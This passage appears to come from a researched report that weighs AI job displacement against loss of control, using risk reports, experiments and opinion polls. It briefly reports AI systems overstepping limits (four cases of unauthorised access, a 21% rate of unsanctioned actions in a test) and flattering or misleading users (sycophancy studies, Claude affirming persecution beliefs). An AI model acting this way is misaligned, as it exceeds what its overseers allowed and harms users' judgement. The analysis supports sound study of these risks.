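In November 2026, METR considered a related danger, that AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to private data for this work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors.

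That may be a fair commercial reason, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement, because nobody outside the two organisations can check the redacted evidence. The evidence on jobs is easier to check because economists can compare private payroll records with public surveys. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own view.

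### No past catastrophes to count

Economists studying job displacement have millions of employment records and several earlier waves of automation to compare them with. There is no record of a catastrophe in which people lost control of AI, so researchers have to infer that risk from smaller failures and from the absence of large ones.

A run of trials without a failure is weak evidence that a rare failure won't occur. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. After 43 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 7%. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

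After finding the fourth case of unauthorised access, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as serious as the four already known. In most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to break into anything, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful estimate of the danger. In the UK institute's test, where the model did have the opportunity, the rate of unsanctioned actions was nine in 43, or 21%. The larger search may also have missed cases, since Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents.

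A model's clean record is also much weaker evidence about a more capable successor than about the model itself. METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had used it for several weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic warns in its risk report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

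None of this shows that the risk is high. Contrived tests may exaggerate it, since real agents seldom face situations with no harmless option. The tests are much better for finding faults that developers can then work on than for estimating the kind of probability used in Jones's model.

### Loneliness and dependence on chatbots

Researchers can measure effects on users more directly by assigning people to different chatbots and comparing the results. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to a text chatbot, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent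 with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that resembles an addiction.

The chatbot's design had mixed effects. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

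That last finding is the most alarming and the least certain. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how much to use it. Heavy use might make people lonely, or lonely people might use chatbots more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one. The trial is reasonable evidence that chatbot design has modest effects over four weeks, and it gives some reason for concern about heavy use.

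### Flattering answers

The evidence is stronger for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also considered its answers better and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, so it doesn't show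 whether anyone's relationships suffered.

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect on political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. Talking to a flattering chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while talking to a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. Participants saw the flattering chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

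These experiments weaken the argument that AI must be serving people because they choose to use it and rate it highly. A company that trains its models on users' ratings will tend to reward flattery, even if nobody there wants it. Such a system could have direct alignment but lack social alignment, since some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

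*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find out how often such problems arise outside experiments. It shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment* but looks at individuals rather than institutions. Automated classifiers rated whether each conversation might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's values with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

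Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote complete messages to a partner that the user seemed to send unchanged. Milder cases appeared in roughly one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they rose over time for reasons the researchers could not establish.

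A rate of one in 1,300 is low, but it amounts to about 1,150 conversations in the sample. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such cases. The classifiers measured potential harm. The researchers could rarely see what users did next, and a conversation that looks unhealthy may have had no effect on someone's life. Users also tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, much as participants in the experiments preferred flattery.

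These harms are mostly smaller than losing a job, but they can affect people whose jobs are safe. They also suggest that people may willingly hand over some of their judgement to AI well before an employer or government gives them a reason to.

### Measured benefits

Some of the strongest evidence of benefit comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft compared MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests, with generalist doctors on simulated cases. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and doctors with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

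The gap on typical cases matters more, because few patients have the puzzling illnesses that journals publish. A 33-point difference would mean 33 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases. But the patients were simulated, so the study measured accuracy rather than recovery. Real patients leave out symptoms, and a correct diagnosis helps only if treatment follows.

A smaller study, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025), measured health itself. It randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either a purpose-built therapy chatbot or a waiting list. After four weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the chatbot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. People on a waiting list know they are not getting treatment, which can exaggerate the difference,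 and staff monitored the chatbot's messages for safety. Unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, though, this one had a group without the chatbot, so it can support a claim that the chatbot helped.

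## What experts and the public say worries them most

Rankings of job loss and loss of control vary between surveys, largely because the questions differ. When AI researchers write down their biggest worry, about as many name job loss as loss of control, and most name something else. Specialists who estimate the chance of a catastrophe rate dangerous AI capabilities as a likelier cause than unemployment, but the gap almost disappears if they assume governments and companies take sensible precautions. Americans call both concerns very important when they rate them separately, but lean towards economic worries when they have to choose.

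People with identical opinions could give all of these answers. Suppose everyone in a town rates their worry about jobs at 9 out of 10 and about losing control of AI at 8. If a pollster asks which worries them more, everyone will say jobs. If the pollster asks whether each one is very important, everyone will say yes to both. And if the townspeople think loss of control is less likely but would do far more damage, they could name it first when asked about the worst outcome. A forced choice shows which worry ranks higher but not by how much. Separate ratings show how strong each worry is, though they often hide the ranking.

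### What AI researchers name first

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 survey responses from people who had recently published AI papers. They believe their survey is the largest of AI researchers so far. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer.

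| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues stress that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first. They call this a corrective to the AI safety field's attention to speculative, long-term dangers. In their view, most researchers see AI as what Narayanan and Kapoor call a normal technology, and policymakers should focus on harms that already concern the public.

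The 3.4% for existential risk depends on how the answers were categorised. Alignment and control is a separate category, in which one respondent feared "making increasingly high-stakes decisions" with AI that might not share our interests. Adding its 4.0% gives 7.4%, slightly more than the share for jobs. Some answers may be in both categories, so the combined share could be as low as 4.0%.

Adding the related categories of inequality, deskilling and the loss of human creativity to jobs raises the total for economic concerns to at most 14.2% of answers. Adding disempowerment, lack of human oversight, very advanced AI and unspecified fears about safety to the concern about whether AI serves human-centred goals gives at most 13.9%. The two concerns are therefore about equally common whether the categories are narrow or wide. Even with the wide definitions, more than 70% of answers mentioned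 neither concern.

The question measures what is most on people's minds, which matters for public debate, but not how large they think each risk is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still write "misinformation", because it is already happening. A small share of answers naming extinction therefore doesn't mean that few researchers consider it possible.

The low response rate adds uncertainty. Of the 99,516 researchers who received an invitation, 7.6% started the survey and about 5% finished it. If those who worried most about extinction were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 1.7% instead of 3.4%. If they were half as likely to reply, it would be about 6.6%. Existential risk could therefore rank well behind jobs or almost level with them, even without counting the alignment category.

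The answers also date from June and July 2024, more than two years ago, when AI agents were far less capable. At the time, 51% of the researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), so a repeat of the survey might find more concern about control if recent progress has convinced more researchers that AGI is inevitable. It might also find more concern about jobs. Researchers at companies, who may see new tools earlier, were already somewhat more likely than those elsewhere to mention jobs (9% against 7%).

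### How specialists rate the chance of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They can then correct misunderstandings or change their minds without deferring to the most senior expert. This study held rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

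The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those in their own areas of knowledge. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Giving 20 points to the top level meant estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody added new safeguards, then assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

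| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | between about 11% and 19% | 11% |

The range for inequality and unemployment is an inference from the study's other results. The estimate with safeguards was 11%. The largest reductions that Saeri and colleagues report, between eight and ten points, were for other risks, so the starting figure for this one was probably no higher than about 19%.

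The panel considered dangerous capabilities the likelier source of catastrophe if no new safeguards were introduced, but rated the two risks nearly equal if they were. This may mean that experts think precautions would do more to contain dangerous systems than to protect people's livelihoods. One expert on the panel described inequality as "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems", which a developer's safety team can do little about. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher initial estimates also had more room to fall.

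The category definitions also affect the comparison. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through deception, cyberattacks or weapons design, including through deliberate misuse by people. "AI misalignment", in which a system acts against the goals of its designers or users, is closer to loss of control. The panel put misalignment at 9% with safeguards, slightly below inequality and unemployment. That economic category is also broad, covering worse working conditions as well as lost jobs.

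### When $100 billion counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophe is a bigger problem for the comparison. The top level of harm starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and it also includes outcomes such as a total surveillance state. Under the scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to rate each risk by the highest level that any kind of harm reached. A risk that killed nobody but caused $100 billion in losses therefore belonged in the same category as one that killed more than a million people.

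Economists would value those two outcomes very differently. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the $100 billion financial threshold. If displaced workers each lost two years' pay, or $130,000, about 770,000 of them would lose $100 billion in total. That is roughly half a percent of American workers, and the threshold applied to the whole world over five years.

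Some experts may have had something much worse in mind, because that level of the scale is also described as "economic collapse". Others may not have counted lost pay as a financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after experts in a pilot test found it too low. The percentages for dangerous capabilities and unemployment are similar, but they could refer to harms of very different sizes, so they don't show that the panel considered the two equally bad.

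The percentages also can't be reliably combined, because the risk categories overlap and a single AI-assisted attack could count under several of them. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new safeguards are introduced. Treating those risks as independent would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the figures.

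The panel's answers changed when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick, from the full list, up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If each expert had picked three risks at random, every risk would have received 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but only 20th for severity. Part of the difference comes from who answered, since only specialists had rated the severity of each risk. Some of it is probably because some harms are easier to picture than others.

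### The dispute over extinction probabilities

The Delphi study asked about catastrophe in general. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, asked specifically for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that this kind of question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for them to describe the problem in another way. They also point out that the organisation behind that series of surveys focuses on existential risk.

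The objection about uncertainty has some merit. A researcher who says 5% may have a worked-out model of how AI could kill everyone, or may just be choosing a small number above zero, and a table of results doesn't show which. A single probability also leaves out what people think of AI's benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% expected both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

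AI experts are not necessarily skilled forecasters, and they have put the chance of extinction much higher than superforecasters have. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes, and that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

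They also compare their 21.5% figure with the results of forecasting tournaments, in which forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. Most of that gap could come from definitions, because the tournaments counted only events that killed more than 800 million people.

But governments need some view of how likely the worst outcome is to decide how much to spend on safety or whether to slow development. An open-ended question about people's worries avoids false precision, but it can't provide that view. In Jones's first model, doubling the yearly risk reversed the recommendation. Experts' estimates are much too rough to settle a choice that depends so heavily on the exact risk, though they can show that many informed people don't consider the risk negligible.

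The Delphi method addresses part of the objection, because experts could express uncertainty by spreading their points over several levels of harm and had to read other people's reasons. Many still disagreed about the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues report sharper disagreement over misalignment and dangerous capabilities than over risks such as cybercrime, where there are past cases to learn from. More rounds of questions would probably not resolve this disagreement, since the missing evidence is about events that have never happened.

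Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that regulators of nuclear power or aviation would treat risks of 10% as intolerable. That comparison is fair for a 10% chance of a million deaths but much less persuasive for a 10% chance of losing $100 billion across the world economy, and the study's figures do not separate the two.

### How Americans rate each concern separately

Pollsters rarely ask the public to estimate probabilities. They usually ask how important or worrying an issue is, and most Americans rate both human control and jobs high.

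Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. If exactly 80% gave each answer, at least 60% gave both. Most Americans therefore don't treat these as competing concerns, at least when neither requires them to give anything up.

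Control and jobs both came well ahead of some other aims. About half of adults gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Americans did not rate every aim highly, so the tie between control and jobs is more informative.

Support for human control may reflect a milder concern than extinction. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people how they would want medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Most (81%) wanted an AI and a human together, and only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone. Someone who wants a doctor to check a scan may also want AI "under human control" without having thought about machines taking over.

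Many people still express worry when polls mention survival directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have increased concern.

The share worried about mass unemployment is almost the same. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 in which 71% of respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Job loss ranked second among the concerns listed, behind political chaos. The two polls took place 13 months apart and used different methods, so the two-point difference means very little.

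Small differences in wording can affect poll results. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in the US now say they are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Even the liberal figure is below the 73% of all adults who agreed in Quinnipiac's poll that AI "could potentially threaten" survival. People can agree that a threat is possible more easily than they can say they worry about it.

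The options a poll offers also affect answers about how fast AI is developing. When AP-NORC offered three answers, 64% chose "too fast". Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, and 77% favoured a slower pace, with 47% wanting companies to slow down and 30% wanting them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some people who chose "about right" in the AP-NORC poll might well have picked a slowdown from Quinnipiac's list.

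Most of these questions involve no trade-off. Quinnipiac included one that did, asking whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development; 86% supported the requirement and 9% opposed it. This is stronger evidence of a preference than a rating of importance, though respondents would not have felt the drawbacks of slower development directly.

### When Americans have to choose

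*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a July 2026 post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes a survey that asked voters which worried them more, AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. Voters could not choose both equally, and they leaned towards the economy. The post gives no percentages, so the size of the lead is unknown.

The wording allows other explanations of the result. "Disruption in the economy" covers prices, pensions and whole industries as well as jobs, while "falling out of human control" doesn't mention that anyone might die. People might answer differently if asked to compare losing their job with human extinction. Those who chose the economy may also simply have expected economic disruption to happen sooner.

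The post also reports that job displacement was voters' second-biggest worry about AI, just behind whether they could trust and rely on AI models. It argues that the two concerns overlap at work, because employees who fear for their careers are worried about who controls the technology. The author's interpretation fits the theory that workers lose influence when employers stop needing them, but the survey question treated the two concerns as alternatives.

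In September, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. People chose human misuse by 52% to 33%. Three-quarters of Americans may worry about human survival, but many of them seem to be thinking of people using AI to attack others.

Experts also rank human misuse high among their concerns. AI researchers named malicious use and misuse most often in their open answers, and members of the Delphi panel chose weapons and cyberattacks most often when picking three risks. These surveys used different questions and reached very different people, so this result depends much less on survey format than the ranking of jobs against loss of control does. A policymaker guided closely by public and expert opinion might address misuse before jobs or loss of control.

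### Party, age and occupation

Majorities of both parties in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. The parties differed more on the pace of AI development, which about three-quarters of Democrats thought was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans were also more likely to consider economic growth and competition with China highly important, and both could suffer if the government slowed AI down.

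Other polls show a smaller party gap. In a poll from 9–11 May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question about three weeks later, the figures were 71% and 66%. Among independents, the share fell from 69% to 59%. Opinion probably didn't shift that much in three weeks, and sampling and wording can move results for small groups considerably.

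The polls do not consistently show either younger or older people to be more concerned. The first YouGov poll found that young adults were more likely than older people to worry that AI would replace jobs they depended on, but also more likely to believe that its economic gains would benefit everyone. In the second, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. The different age bands may explain part of this, since hiring in occupations exposed to AI has been weakest for workers in their early twenties, but not for those in their late thirties.

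People with less education worry more about their own jobs. Columbia Gorge News reports a June 2026 poll in which about 40% of voters with a high school education or less were very concerned about AI replacing their jobs. Generative AI is most useful for office work, and graduates do much of that work. Less educated workers may therefore be less likely to lose their jobs to AI but still have more to fear from losing them, because they have fewer savings and fewer other jobs to move to.

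Lower-wage workers gave similar answers in a January poll. *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that 49% thought they could lose their jobs to AI and 56% thought they might have to change jobs because of it. Asked about AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs, 70% said they would stop its development. The question mentioned that harm but no benefits, so the 70% figure probably overstates support for a ban.

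Many other workers expect AI to harm other people's jobs but not their own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. A Fox News poll of voters found a similar contrast. Voters thought AI was hurting job creation rather than helping it, by 56% to 21%. They were almost evenly split on whether it was hurting or helping their own lives, at 30% to 26%, and 43% said it made no difference.

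This gap could affect voting. People who worry about unemployment in general may support retraining programmes without changing parties over the issue, but those who expect to lose their own jobs might switch. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that job losses, including his own, were his main concern about AI. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said he could not control where the technology was going.

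### Whether worry has grown

American liberals and conservatives have diverged since 2023 in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's 2023 figures, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. Liberal concern has since risen by 19 percentage points, while conservative concern has barely changed. This suggests that existential risk may be becoming a partisan issue.

American voters have become more positive about AI on some measures. In *How Do American Voters Feel About AI?*, James and Elbaum compared answers to identical questions that the polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters in July 2023 and August 2025. They found that voters had become more hopeful about AI and also more open to regulating it. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the share of voters who say AI makes them worried has fallen over three years but is still around four in ten.

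People can become more hopeful and more fearful about AI at the same time, because someone who uses a chatbot every day may find it helpful and also conclude that the technology is more powerful than they had thought. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

Trust is low whichever harm people have in mind. In a 2026 Pew Research Center study, summarised in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies' ability to develop it responsibly. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too fast, and 40% expected it to be worse for society. Experts share some of this unease. O'Donovan and colleagues note that when Pew Research Center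 (2025) surveyed the public and 1,013 AI experts, the experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation.

### Evidence from other countries

Americans may not be typical. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with members of the British public surveyed in 2023 by the UK's Office for National Statistics. The top three choices in both groups, from a list of possible harms, were disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Neither unemployment nor extinction was among them. The British public's fourth choice was worse customer service.

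The groups disagreed much more about the benefits. In Britain, 36% of the public did not believe AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. Some 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. A British voter and an AI researcher may therefore fear similar things but want different policies, because the voter sees less reason to accept any risk.

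The researchers' survey had respondents in 92 countries, but a quarter worked in the United States and only 17% in low- and middle-income countries, most of them in China or India. The questions were available only in English. The Delphi panel was even less global, with 79% of its members from Europe or North America. Neither study can show how the two concerns would rank among experts in most poorer countries, where workers often have less social protection if they lose their jobs.

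## Whether fear of extinction distracts from nearer harms

Critics of extinction warnings argue that they draw attention, money and lawmakers' time away from harms that AI already causes. Polls find that most Americans care about both human control and jobs, but their government can still act on only one. In experiments, reading about extinction made people take that risk more seriously but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. There is much less evidence on whether the warnings affect budgets and legislation, where distraction is more plausible.

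### The case for distraction

Legislatures can hold only so many hearings and foundations can make only so many grants, so more attention to extinction leaves less for other problems. Companies may prefer the focus on extinction, because a rule for superintelligent systems that nobody has built costs them little this year, while a rule on biased hiring software or polluting data centres affects things they already sell or own.

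In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, argues that fear of extinction distracts from nearer harms. She says that executives market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable the systems are, and that they lobby to regulate themselves so that existing laws won't make them liable. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

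In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development because of the risk to humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points out that they did so just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. Under this version of the argument, the executives could sincerely fear extinction and still find it a convenient subject.

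The worry predates ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, experts said that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. A 2023 Nature editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and responds to it.

### Why the two concerns may support each other

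In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the argument that fear of extinction distracts from nearer harms into steps. According to this argument, talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. Present harms supposedly get less attention as a result.

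They find little evidence that talk of extinction has caused any of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth. Warning the public that AI might kill everyone is also a risky way for companies to avoid regulation. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the risks.

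This is a good reply to the claim that the warnings are a trick, but a weaker reply to Lennard, because a distraction can be convenient without anyone having planned it. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data might reduce present harms without reducing the risk of extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

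Whether the concerns compete probably depends on the policy. Independent testing could catch both a biased hiring tool and an agent that deceives its users. Some people who reject talk of extinction also want better testing. The AI Now Institute's *Press* page reports that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, considers extinction claims unsubstantiated but points to the rigorous methods that already exist for assessing risk. Retraining helps displaced workers but does nothing to keep AI under control. Labour ministries usually fund it, though, so it may compete less directly with AI safety than work on bias does. Critics of the focus on extinction have mostly been concerned with bias, misinformation and surveillance, and the evidence below rarely separates jobs from those harms.

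Arvind Narayanan, one of the two computer scientists who describe AI as a normal technology, has said he was wrong about the argument that fear of extinction distracts from nearer harms. He sees no such distraction in public opinion or policy. He thinks campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

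### Three experiments with news headlines

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

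Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, depending on their group. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested.

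| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
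| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read headlines about existential risk considered AI more capable of causing it. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also rose, though only one rise was significant. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment (P = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so without an adjustment they could expect three or four false positives if the headlines had no effect. But their main conclusion is that there is no effect, and a stricter test makes that conclusion easier to reach, so the adjustment alone is a poor reason to dismiss the fall.

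Study 3 is a better reason because it was larger and the fall did not reappear. Its published figures imply, with 95% confidence, that reading about existential risk lowered the perceived impact and likelihood of immediate harm by no more than about 0.2 points each on a ten-point scale. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't rule out a larger effect in the UK.

Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they took existential harm to mean human extinction. People may have used the top of the scale for anything they considered very serious. Their greater worry about present harms therefore seems to reflect how likely they think those harms are. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than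 Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

A more important limitation of the design is that the control group read nothing, so the experiments show what happens when people read about extinction on top of whatever they already know. Critics worry that coverage of extinction replaces coverage of nearer harms, since a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has less room for a story about lost jobs. Comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about present harms would come closer to testing this, and Hoes and Gilardi have published the data.

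### Messages meant to make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would motivate people. They are campaigners who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously themselves and want messages that will build public demand for regulation.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. These forced choices give only relative scores, so a message can come last and still persuade many people.

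Overall, jobs scored highest, children also scored well, and existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract states that existential risk was lowest "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their test clearly supports talking about jobs, but it supports talking about relationships only where children are involved. Mental health scored poorly, largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the mental health average was zero, meaning people picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

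Picking a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

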